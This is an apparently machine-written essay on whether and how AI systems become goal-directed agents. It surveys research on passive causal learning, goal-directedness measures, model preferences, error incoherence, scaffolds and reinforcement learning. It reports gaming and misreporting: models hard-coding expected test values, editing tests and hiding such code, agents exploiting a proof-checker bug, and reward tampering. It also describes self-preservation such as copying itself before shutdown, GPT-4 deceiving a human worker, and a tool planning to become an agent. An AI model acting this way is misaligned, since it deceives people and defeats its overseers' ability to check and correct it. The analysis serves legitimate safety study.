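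### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

A predictor that has learned the results of past experiments may still be unable to handle something new. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a system can learn how to experiment just by studying records of experiments.

The researchers built small artificial worlds with five variables, A to E, and changed the causal connections in every round. A player had five steps to set variables to high or low values and see what happened, and then had to make one particular variable as large as possible. The researchers wrote an expert program that intervened on every variable in turn, worked out the connections and chose the best action. They trained a neural network to imitate records of the expert, so during training the network never acted and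 never received a reward.

In the training records, D never influenced E, even indirectly. The researchers then had the network act in worlds where D was the main influence on E or lay on the main path to it. The network scored close to the maximum, which it could not have done by only memorising which variables tend to affect which. Its choices also matched the best ones more often than those of several simpler strategies, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value or changing the variable most strongly correlated with the target.

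The network needed varied examples to do this. The original records covered 1,277 possible patterns of connections. With only 428, the network did worse in the new worlds, and with 195 it did poorly. In a harder version with ten variables, the network's input indicated which five mattered. It learned to experiment on those five and ignore the rest, even for combinations that had never appeared in training.

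Experiments were still necessary in the new worlds. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the experimental phase, or let the network watch the variables without changing them, it did much worse, as one would expect from the causal hierarchy theorem. The network did not need to act to learn how to experiment, but somebody had to intervene in each new world to discover its connections. A person could do this for the network. If it printed "set D to high" and a technician did so and typed in the result, the network would get the same information as if it had set D itself, but the technician would be able to refuse the request.

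Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text. It played games in which one feature, either colour, shape or texture, determined whether choosing an object earned a reward. The model could change an object's colour, for example, and then see whether choosing the odd one out earned the reward. Its instructions contained four worked games in which only two of the three features mattered. It could then solve games that depended on the third, but only if the worked games included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

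This ability was rather fragile. For each condition, the researchers had compared ten sets of worked games by testing them on other games, and picked the best set. The model did worse when the experiments in the worked games ended as soon as they revealed the answer, especially if the new feature was texture. Texture always came last in the order of testing, so it never appeared in an experiment.

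Chinchilla, which dates from 2022, gives clearer evidence about passive learning than the leading models of 2025 and 2026. Those models are far more capable, but they have usually had further training.

Pearl argued in 2018 that a system that only fits data, without reference to the world outside the data, can't reason about actions and experiments. Lampinen and colleagues reply that a learner can be passive even when its data are not purely observational. The internet is full of scientific papers and accounts of people fixing faulty programs, which describe what someone changed, what happened and why. A model that reads them learns from other people's interventions. This answers the claim that passive learners are confined to correlations, but the learner still depends on earlier agents to have done the experiments. Lampinen and colleagues tested only tiny worlds, and they expect systems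 that also learn from their own attempts to be more robust.

### Mistaking one's own choices for evidence

Imitating experts can go badly wrong when the experts know something that the records leave out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box contains the prize always opens that box. A model trained on records of these games will learn, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

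Suppose the model plays the game itself without knowing where the prize is. It picks a box at random, in line with its records. Because it treats this choice as if the expert had made it, it then predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, when the true chance is 50%.

The same mistake can prevent a system from learning. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambler facing five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which machine is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose an imitator plays machine 3 and loses. Losing is three times as likely on a bad machine, so the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, should fall to a third. But if the imitator also treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, it multiplies the odds by six, because an expert is six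 times as likely to play a machine if it is the best. Overall the odds double, so the imitator becomes more confident in machine 3 every time it loses there.

In two of the three simulated runs that Ortega and colleagues show, the deluded imitator mostly kept playing a bad machine. When they made it ignore its own choices as evidence and learn only from the payouts, it settled on the best machine in all three. Doing this in general requires tracking which parts of the record the system produced itself, as well as training in which an expert shows what he would have done in the situations the system gets into. Ortega and colleagues say that records of what experts did are not enough in general, because the hidden information the experts used may be unknown.

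This is consistent with the results of Lampinen and colleagues, whose network learned only from records. Their expert in the five-variable worlds first did experiments that appeared in the record and then acted on the results, whereas the expert with the boxes used information that never appeared in the record. Records of people finding something out are therefore safer to imitate than records of people who already knew the answer. Ortega and colleagues also expect the problem to be negligible where observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

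A version of this problem arises whenever a language model continues its own text. If it invents a fact in one sentence, it may continue as if someone who knew had written that sentence. This happens because the model's predictions have become choices. A model that only reads other people's records, and leaves the choices to them, doesn't have the problem. So the problem makes it harder to turn a predictor into a good agent, but gives no reason to think a predictor must be an agent.

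### What a learner gains by choosing its data

The best argument for agency here is efficiency. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that a system able to choose its data will learn much faster than one that takes whatever it is given.

Suppose a drug works at any dose above some threshold between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, and a researcher wants to find the threshold to within one milligram. She tries 500 first, then 250 if that works or 750 if it doesn't. Each test halves the remaining range, and because 2^10 = 1,024, ten tests are enough. With randomly chosen doses, she would need on the order of a thousand. Even after 1,000 random doses, the gap between the highest dose that failed and the lowest that worked would still be about two milligrams on average. In general, the number of tests needed to reach an error of ε grows roughly with log(1/ε) if she can choose each dose after seeing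 the last result, and with 1/ε if the doses are random.

Gwern presents this as a toy problem, and the advantage is often smaller. Real patients vary, so one test can't show whether a dose works. For the common task of comparing several treatments, he cites gains of 50% or more from assigning more patients to the treatments whose results are hardest to estimate. He also notes that a trial whose results are checked as it runs can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed trial would need.

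Passively collected data probably have gaps that more of the same data won't fill. Competent people avoid the worst mistakes, so their records rarely show what happens after one. A program trained on records of good drivers may not respond well once the car is sliding sideways. At the other extreme, records of a robot arm moving at random might not contain a single successful grip. A system that can try something, observe the result and improve its next attempt doesn't have to rely on chance for the examples it needs.

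### Who has to choose

In the dose example, the learner doesn't have to choose the doses. The researcher could choose them while a program estimated the threshold, or a few lines of code could choose them, since each step tests the dose in the middle of the remaining range. The code is given a goal, but it requires no information about drugs, and its task ends once it has found the threshold.

Harder problems don't have a single range to cut in half, but a predictor can still help separate code choose experiments. The predictor gives a probability for the outcome of each possible experiment, and the code picks an experiment whose outcome is uncertain. A yes-or-no result carries one bit of information if the predictor assigns "yes" a probability of 50%, and about half a bit on average if it assigns 90%. Following this rule would waste time on coin tosses, whose outcomes are always uncertain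 but teach nothing. It would be better to train several predictors on different parts of the data and pick an experiment for which their predictions differ.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes this kind of separation for a much more capable system. Its predictor would learn from a fixed set of data, and any agency the system needed would be in separate code that people could inspect.

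Separating the predictor from the chooser doesn't remove agency from the whole system, because together they would still pass the causal test, as a biologist and AlphaFold would. But people can read the code and see its goal. If training scores the predictor only on how well it predicts each result after the experiment has been chosen, it isn't rewarded for steering that choice. If its makers instead rewarded it for its average accuracy over a whole research programme, it might learn to give answers that led to experiments with easily predicted results.

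When experiments are slow, a person can choose which ones to run. A person can't choose among millions of images while a program is training on them, but code separate from that program can. Gwern's argument about speed is therefore a stronger objection to having a human choose than to separating the chooser from the learner.

This argument is strongest in original research, where there may be no simple rule for which experiments are worth doing. The researcher could find the threshold in ten tests only because someone had already decided to vary the dose. If such decisions take as much intelligence as interpreting the results, a person or another highly capable system has to make them. A system that made them better than people do could learn faster than a predictor whose experiments people chose, even if both learned equally well from each result.

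## Whether more capable systems are more goal-directed

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares observed that AI systems were bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and that they showed little sign of wanting anything. He claimed that these were more or less the same fact. If he was right, a system that could carry out months of original research would have to want something, and nobody could build very capable AI that lacked goals.

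### Long tasks and wanting

Soares used "wanting" to mean a pattern of behaviour rather than a feeling: a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He wouldn't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but he might start to describe one as having a goal if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

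He argues that long tasks in the real world rarely go to plan, so a system that finishes them must keep finding new plans for the same target. A system that switched to a new target at every obstacle would seldom finish one. Suppose a system makes a mistake on 1% of its steps, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the task. Its chance of success falls to 50% after 69 steps. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, it can take about 690 steps before its chance falls that low.

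Soares added that the target need not be the one developers trained the system to pursue, though he acknowledged giving even less argument for this claim. Evolution favoured people who passed on their genes, but people came to want good food, warmth and friends, and later invented birth control.

One reply is that a supplied goal would be enough, since it has to last only as long as the task. A critic predicted that AI would write books full of foreshadowing without having goals that carried over from one situation to another. He expected most of its apparent agency to come from scaffolds, the ordinary code that calls a model repeatedly. Others answered that nobody could check such a prediction without a way to determine how tool-like a system was.

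The reply is right about what Soares's argument proves. Determining whether training on long tasks also produces standing goals requires separate evidence about how training works.

### Coherence theorems

Yudkowsky and others have offered a mathematical reason to expect competent systems to have consistent goals. Suppose a traveller prefers the coast road to the main road, the main road to the toll road, and the toll road to the coast road, and will pay a dollar to switch to a route she prefers. Someone can sell her three switches in a row, leaving her on her original route and three dollars poorer.

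The best-known theorem in this area, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns preferences over lotteries. If someone's preferences contain no cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and meet a few other conditions, that person chooses as if maximising the expected value of a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. Those who expect capable systems to have goals argue that a competent system would not make trades that are sure to lose money, so it must meet the conditions and act like a maximiser.

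This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because, as Karnofsky noted, one can fit preferences to any behaviour. One could say that the arrival-time program maximises the accuracy of the times it displays, but this doesn't suggest that it will try to change the traffic.

The theorem also requires the traveller to be able to compare any two options. Suppose she has no settled preference between a week by the sea and a week in the mountains, and a 5-dollar difference in price wouldn't give her one. She isn't exactly indifferent, because then the 5 dollars would decide it, so no utility function fits her preferences. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has argued that she can still avoid being exploited if she never chooses anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Without this rule, she could swap the sea for the mountains, and then the mountains for the same week by the sea at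 5 dollars more.

The theorem also doesn't require preferences to last for any particular length of time. A navigation program might choose a toll road in the morning, because one passenger is in a hurry, and avoid it in the afternoon, because another is short of money. Its choices are coherent within each trip. Any inconsistency between the trips matters only to someone affected by both, such as the owner of a taxi fleet. The owner may well want the program to make consistent trade-offs all day, so commercial pressure could produce coherent systems even though the theorem doesn't require them.

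### METR's time horizon

The best-known measurements of success on long tasks come from METR. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how each model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. A model with a 12-hour horizon can do about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, though it may finish them much faster.

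*Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, estimates a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". In the January figures, the horizon doubled about every 89 days from 2024 onward. Later estimates by other organisations put the doubling time at about four months.

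METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound. A correction in March 2026 cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. The measurements are also for a 50% chance of success, which is too low for many practical uses.

Even with these limits, the horizon grew by a factor of about 200 in three years, so models have become much better at pursuing a target through a long series of steps. But METR sets the target for each task by giving the model an instruction and scoring the result. If the same model can make a program faster or make it use less memory, depending on which it is asked to do, then the instruction determines what the model uses its skill for.

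Success on long tasks doesn't rule out a standing goal either. An agent that wanted people to keep using it would have a reason to work hard at whatever they asked, so it could get the same score on METR's tasks as a system that had no goal until it read the instruction.

### How well a goal explains behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a measure based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in saying something has a goal when this helps us predict what it will do. The measure gives a degree of goal-directedness, rather than a yes or no like the causal test in *Discovering Agents*.

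Their example is another mouse, which sees whether some cheese is to its left or its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. To predict this mouse, they consider a whole range of imaginary mice that pursue the cheese with different degrees of success but are otherwise as random as possible. They pick the one that best predicts the real mouse and compare its predictions with those of a coin toss. The best match also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, so the score, using natural logarithms, is

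0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that moved at random would score zero. One that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always ran away from it, because the measure shows how far the result is from chance in either direction. A system that cannot affect an outcome always scores zero for it, so a weather model has no goal-directedness towards the weather.

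MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small simulated grid, which an agent had to cross to reach a goal square without being blown over a cliff. When they made the agent act at random more often, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal area, the score for reaching it also fell, even though the agent was still doing as well as possible. Many ways of behaving succeed at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the goal.

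This explains why success at harder tasks can raise the score. A task with more decisions also provides more evidence. The maximum score is about 6.9 for ten separate choices between two options, compared with 0.69 for one. But the measure can't distinguish a system that isn't trying from one that is trying and failing. For example, a clumsy mouse that loves cheese may score no higher than a nimble mouse that has little interest in it.

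The result also depends on which outcome is treated as the goal. Almost any fixed behaviour looks perfectly goal-directed if the supposed goal is to behave in exactly that way. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that it wouldn't be very informative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. A system can also score highly on their measure for an outcome that merely accompanied its real goal in the situations tested, so the measure is a poor guide to what the system would pursue elsewhere.

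### Ability that models leave unused

To separate effort from ability, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its relevant skills. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (result its skills predict − random result).

For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Two blocks chosen at random have an average total height of 15 centimetres. If the model measures blocks well enough to average 17, but its towers average 16.5, its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75. A model that measured badly could still score 1 by making full use of the skill it had.

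Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The tasks included building tall towers and dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some versions, the software replaced one action in five with a random one and sometimes interrupted with an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The researchers separately tested skills such as measuring and stacking, then used simulations to predict how well each model should do on the whole task.

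Most models did worse than expected from their skills. They could take unlimited noisy measurements of a block, but every model took fewer when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to using their full abilities.

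Effort did not consistently increase with ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at stacking blocks in a requested arrangement, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan the arrangement, so they got lower scores. However, the models ranked fairly similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model as well as the task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" modestly improved its towers, but did not close the gap.

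These results count against assuming that a more able model must be more goal-directed. They are weaker evidence about the models of 2026, because Everitt and colleagues used one simple environment and left out models that reason at length before answering, since those models often invented the environment's replies. A model may also appear to lack effort because it plans poorly. Everitt and colleagues also point out that they tested only how well models pursued the goal in the prompt. A model that stopped measuring early might have been following a tendency from its training to finish quickly.

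*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports similarly mixed results. The agent coped with changes to its environment that did not affect the task's difficulty, and with tasks that required intermediate goals. But objects that only looked like goals could affect its behaviour even when they were irrelevant to the task.

### Whether models have consistent preferences

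A model could work hard at whatever task it was given and still prefer some states of the world to others in every conversation. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in *Utility Engineering*. They showed 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which outcome in each pair they preferred. The models could answer only "A" or "B".

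The researchers then looked for a utility function that would fit the answers. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ², so the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts the gap into a probability using the normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If the averages are equal, it should choose each outcome half the time.

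More capable models fitted this description better. They had fewer preference cycles like the traveller's. Random answers about three outcomes would produce a cycle 25% of the time, but the largest models' answers did so less than 1% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

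Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models, including some that developers did not intend. For instance, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also tended to give answers that disfavored reversing their strong preferences, though Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that present models resist such changes.

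#### Problems with forced choices

Forced choices can produce a neat ranking from very weak preferences. Someone who has to choose between two nearly identical shades of white paint may pick the same one every time without caring which is on the wall. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports a case study in which the main findings of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate once the answer options included indifference.

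Khan and colleagues also gave survey questions to five leading models and changed only the format, for example by reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. Mazeika and colleagues had partly allowed for this by asking each question with the options in both orders and combining the results. That removes a bias towards the first option, but not other effects of forcing a choice. *Mind the Gap* (2026) avoids a strict choice between two answers, noting that such choices can be very sensitive to wording and may not generalise.

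#### Choices with consequences

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and then start work on them. One experiment offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task. The models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. They also tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. As in the earlier study, more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer preference cycles.

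This is better evidence of standing preferences, because the same tendencies appeared across many choices and affected what the models did next. Wang and colleagues also argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of these tendencies, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. But preferring one task to another is very different from having a goal for the world. A model that picks the less tedious of two tasks may have no aim of reducing tedious work in general.

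Other experiments suggest that models' stated preferences don't reliably guide their behaviour. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred models' preferences from their choices between actions with uncertain results, and found that the inferred preferences described later actions much better than the stated ones did. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models 24 sets of preferences to adopt, and found that standard tests of preference did not consistently account for the models' behaviour in strategic games.

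The preferences may also belong to a character that the model is playing. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) identified a pattern in a model's internal activity that helped predict its choices between tasks. The pattern normally gave harmful tasks a lower score than harmless ones, but this reversed when the model played an evil character. Such a preference lasts only as long as the character, but that could be a long time, because developers train a model to play the same helpful assistant in nearly every conversation.

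#### Whether preferences motivate work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of further choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If the model won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low, such as saving lives in a particular country.

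A panel of AI judges compared 8,400 pairs of these texts without knowing which outcome was at stake. Excluding ties, the judges preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, however. When the researchers added a plea for effort, the judges preferred the resulting text 76.8% of the time.

The models may not have believed that a sponsor would save lives because of an essay. But they did not entirely ignore the consequences. When winning would fund something harmful, the judges preferred their text to one written with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. The preferences that Mazeika and colleagues measured therefore seem to predict answers to similar questions, but there is little sign that models pursue them while doing other tasks.

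### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An agent with the wrong goal should go wrong in a consistent direction. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examined whether language models err in this way or fail differently each time.

Suppose a journey takes 40 minutes, and a program asked four times how long it takes answers 36, 44, 44 and 44. Every answer is wrong by 4 minutes, so the average squared error is 16. The answers average 42, which is 2 minutes too high, so the squared bias is 4. Their variance, the average squared distance from 42, is 12. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

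12 / (4 + 12) = 0.75.

If the program had answered 44 every time, its average squared error would still be 16, but its incoherence would be zero.

They applied versions of this measure to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models. The tasks included difficult science questions, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question.

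The longer models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. This was partly because they reasoned longer about harder questions, but the pattern also held across repeated attempts at the same question, where longer attempts were more incoherent but about as accurate. Hägele and colleagues suggest that random variation builds up over many steps unless something corrects it. Soares thought wanting would solve this problem.

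The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than those of smaller ones on easy questions, but about as incoherent or more so on the hardest questions, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance.

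A model can become more incoherent even as its total error falls. If a larger version of the arrival-time program cut its squared bias from 4 to 1 and its variance from 12 to 6, its total error would fall from 16 to 7, but its incoherence would rise from 0.75 to about 0.86. Averaging four independent answers from the original program would instead cut the variance from 12 to 3 and leave the squared bias at 4, so incoherence would fall to 3/7, or about 0.43. Hägele and colleagues found that combining answers from o4-mini also reduced incoherence, but they note that a system acting in the world often can't go back and try again.

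They predict that failures of advanced AI will often resemble industrial accidents rather than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence supports this only for tasks like theirs, which had clear targets that they think matched what training rewarded. They accept that bias could dominate if developers trained a model towards the wrong target. Hundreds of agents worked together on the attack on Hugging Face, so it was not an accident of this kind.

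### Why the measurements disagree

A single system can score high on some of these measures and low on others. Suppose a navigation system can reach any destination despite closed roads and bad weather. It would have a long time horizon, and its destination would explain its behaviour very well. But if asked whether it would rather the world had more scenic roads or more fast ones, it might answer at random, in which case it would have no consistent preferences. On the rare occasions when it failed, it might get lost somewhere different each time, which would make its errors highly incoherent.

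Soares's argument is about how systems succeed, but error-incoherence describes only how they fail, so models can become better at long tasks while a growing share of their remaining errors is random. Similarly, Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave more consistent answers about their preferences, which is compatible with the finding that capable models sometimes put too little effort into stacking blocks.

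A standing goal would instead produce consistent errors. Suppose the program that runs a taxi fleet had a hidden goal of sending cars past one hotel, and did so whenever it could. Passengers with many different destinations would arrive slightly late, all for the same reason. Hägele and colleagues would call this bias. But an out-of-date map could also cause consistent delays, so an investigator would need to check whether the detours changed when the hotel moved.

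METR's horizons and the scores from Everitt and colleagues are weak evidence of standing goals, because they measure the pursuit of a target that someone else supplied. The preference studies are more relevant, especially those in which a preference could affect unrelated work. In the experiments by Zhou and Ackerman, the models' own rankings of outcomes had no detectable effect on that work, but harmful causes did. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid the causes the researchers chose, so the clearest sign of a standing goal in these experiments may be the result of deliberate training. The effect could also be a learned reaction to certain words rather than an attempt to prevent harm.

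## How a system without goals is turned into an agent

The language models inside today's AI agents began as text predictors. Developers turn such a model into an agent in two ways, by putting ordinary code around it and by training it further.

### The scaffold loop

Suppose the arrival-time program has started showing times an hour late because the clocks have changed, and a programmer wants an AI system to repair it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, describe coding agents that take on a task like this, find the relevant code, edit it, run tests and refine the result. A simple scaffold could produce this behaviour in five steps:

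1. The scaffold puts together a text containing the goal ("make the program show the right times"), a list of permitted commands, and a record of what has happened so far, which is empty at first.
2. It sends the text to the model and asks for the next command.
3. The model continues the text with a command, such as one that runs the program's tests.
4. The scaffold carries out the command.
5. It adds the command and the result to the record, for example that 3 of 40 tests failed, and goes back to step 1.

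The loop ends when the model outputs a message that the job is finished, or when the scaffold reaches its step limit.

On each pass, the model does what it would do with any other text, which is to predict how it continues. After a record in which three tests failed, a likely next line is a command to open the file with the faulty code, because that is what programmers usually do. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, stay the same throughout. They supply the skill, but the other parts of the agent can all be somewhere else:

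| Part of the agent | Where a simple scaffold keeps it | What happens if someone removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The text sent to the model | The model continues with any plausible command |
| Memory | The record of commands and results | The model may ask for the same tests again and again |
| Means of acting | The code that carries out commands | The commands appear on a screen and nothing happens |

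The same weights could serve a thousand of these loops at once, including loops with opposite goals. Each loop would still pass the causal test, because if someone secretly swapped two commands, so that "open" closed a file and "close" opened it, the swap would soon appear in the record and a competent model would adjust how it used them. Miehling and colleagues point out more generally that a system can have a high degree of functional agency because of how its parts interact, even when the parts are much simpler.

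The scaffold executes the chosen action instead of displaying it, which is the step Karnofsky left out of his tool. A programmer who typed in every command the model suggested without checking it would get the same result, though more slowly.

A scaffold can also give the system a standing goal. If the scaffold keeps the sentence "make sure the arrival times are accurate" in a file and loads the file every morning, the system could pursue that goal for years. Anyone with access can read the file, and deleting it removes the goal.

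However, a model trained only on text often makes a poor agent. It predicts what usually comes next in a record like the one it is given, so a record full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely. It may also treat its own guess as something a knowledgeable programmer wrote, the error Ortega and colleagues described. These weaknesses give developers a reason to train the model further.

### Drives learned from human text

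Even without further training, a text predictor can introduce motives that nobody put in the goal into the loop. People wrote most of the text it learned from, and people generally want to stay alive and keep what they have. Suppose an email in the record says that the operators will switch the system off at noon. The model will continue the record with whatever seems likely in such a document. In a maintenance log, the machine would probably shut down without incident, but in a science fiction story it might copy itself to another computer. If the model writes a command to copy the files, the scaffold will carry it out.

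Bengio and colleagues warn that a system that only imitated human goals could be dangerous if it combined ordinary human self-preservation with superhuman abilities, such as running many copies of itself in parallel. Running a system many times also makes rare behaviour more likely to occur. If one loop in 10,000 followed the science fiction story, a company that ran a million loops a day would see this about 100 times a day.

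An imitated drive of this kind depends on the context, unlike a standing goal. A model that resists shutdown in one document may accept it in the next. But a scaffold that runs for weeks builds up a long record, and if that record starts to read like a story about a machine trying to survive, the model's later outputs are likely to fit that story.

It can be hard to tell whether a model is imitating a habit or choosing a means to a goal. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes a case from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. The model was trying to get a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model said it had a vision impairment. The lie served the task, but similar excuses are also common in human writing.

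Developers can also use imitation to aim for results. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of the Decision Transformer, a method that trains a predictor on records of actions labelled with the reward that followed. To get good actions, a user has the predictor continue a record labelled with a high reward. For instance, a user could have a model trained on taxi journeys continue a journey labelled "30 minutes". The model would then tend to produce the turns that fast drivers make, though its training rewarded only accurate prediction.

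### Training on outcomes

In reinforcement learning, developers run the loop on many tasks, score the results, and adjust the model's weights so that the commands in high-scoring attempts become more likely. The text still supplies the goal for each task, but the weights also contain whatever habits raised the score.

One simple version keeps the successful attempts, discards the rest and trains the model to imitate what is left. Suppose a model is learning to repair faulty programs, and the score is whether the repaired program passes its tests. In 98% of attempts the model tries to make a real repair, which passes 60% of the time. In the other 2% it writes code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, which passes 95% of the time. The share of cheating among the attempts that the developers keep is

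0.02 × 0.95 / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.60) ≈ 3.1%.

If the model learns to cheat at this new rate and the pass rates stay the same, it will cheat in about 67% of attempts after ten rounds. The developers asked only for programs that pass their tests, and cheating was the more reliable way to produce them.

Anthropic observed this kind of cheating in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its documentation, quoted in If Anyone Builds It, reports that the model occasionally returned the expected test values instead of writing a general solution, and sometimes changed the tests. Some users said that it also hid such code in other files. If Anyone Builds It concludes that AIs "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. The example is good evidence that training can reward behaviour nobody wanted, but weaker evidence of drive, because a model might take a shortcut out of habit, without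 pursuing anything beyond the end of the task.

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem goal misspecification, where the stated goal differs from what the developers meant. Even a perfect score wouldn't rule out a second problem, goal misgeneralisation, in which the system learns a different goal that happened to produce the right behaviour in training. Suppose developers train a routing agent in a city where the fastest route always uses the ring road. An agent that minimises travel time and an agent that heads for the ring road will earn the same reward, so the score can't determine which one training produces. The difference will appear only when the agent moves to a city with a slow ring road.

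A system might also take control of the mechanism that computes its reward, which Bengio and colleagues call reward tampering. They say one leading developer has already seen a model attempt this unsuccessfully. They also cite a theoretical result that, where tampering is possible, the best way to maximise reward is to tamper and then ensure the system stays switched on. But reinforcement learning need not produce a system that maximises reward. It strengthens behaviour that earned reward during training, so it would not have strengthened tampering in a model that never tampered. The danger is greater if the model can work out for itself what determines its score, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be trying to do.

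The period over which developers count rewards also matters. Training favours a command that helps only 40 steps later if developers score the finished task, but not if they score each command separately. Genewein and colleagues mention proposals to train AI only on immediate or short-term rewards, which could in principle avoid some of the usual reasons for gathering resources and resisting shutdown. However, developers would then need a way to judge each step before they knew how the task turned out.

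Unplanned behaviour can also spread between agents. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues of a group of agents whose only task was to prove increasingly difficult conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents quickly learned of the bug and began to cheat in the same way, but some tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

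A tendency in the weights is harder to remove than a goal in a file. It is present in every scaffold that uses the model, and rewriting the instructions may not affect it. Developers have to notice it, then retrain the model, possibly with a score that has its own faults.

### Whether a tool would plan to become an agent

Armstrong suggests in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool might bring about its own change into an agent. He imagines a tool asked to find the best plan for achieving some goal with its owner's resources, such as money, energy and influence. The tool is itself one of those resources and may be better at the job than anything else the owner could use. For almost any goal, then, the best plan would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and the more intelligent the tool, the better this plan becomes.

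Suppose the owner of a taxi fleet asks a planning program how to reduce waiting times. The average wait will be nine minutes if a dispatcher reads the program's advice every hour, and six if the program sends instructions directly to the cars. If the program is accurate, it should rank the second plan higher.

Armstrong adds that the plan may be harder to recognise. It could be a complicated scheme that turns the tool into an agent as a side effect, or one that leads people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its recommendations.

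The main objection is that proposing a plan isn't the same as wanting it. A navigation program that lists the toll road first doesn't want to go that way. The causal test can tell the two apart. Suppose the fleet's owner makes clear that she will never connect the program to the cars. A tool that scores each plan by what would happen if someone carried it out will still put the direct connection first, because that plan would still produce a six-minute wait. A system that chose its recommendations to gain control would switch to a plan she might accept, perhaps one that reached the same result less openly.

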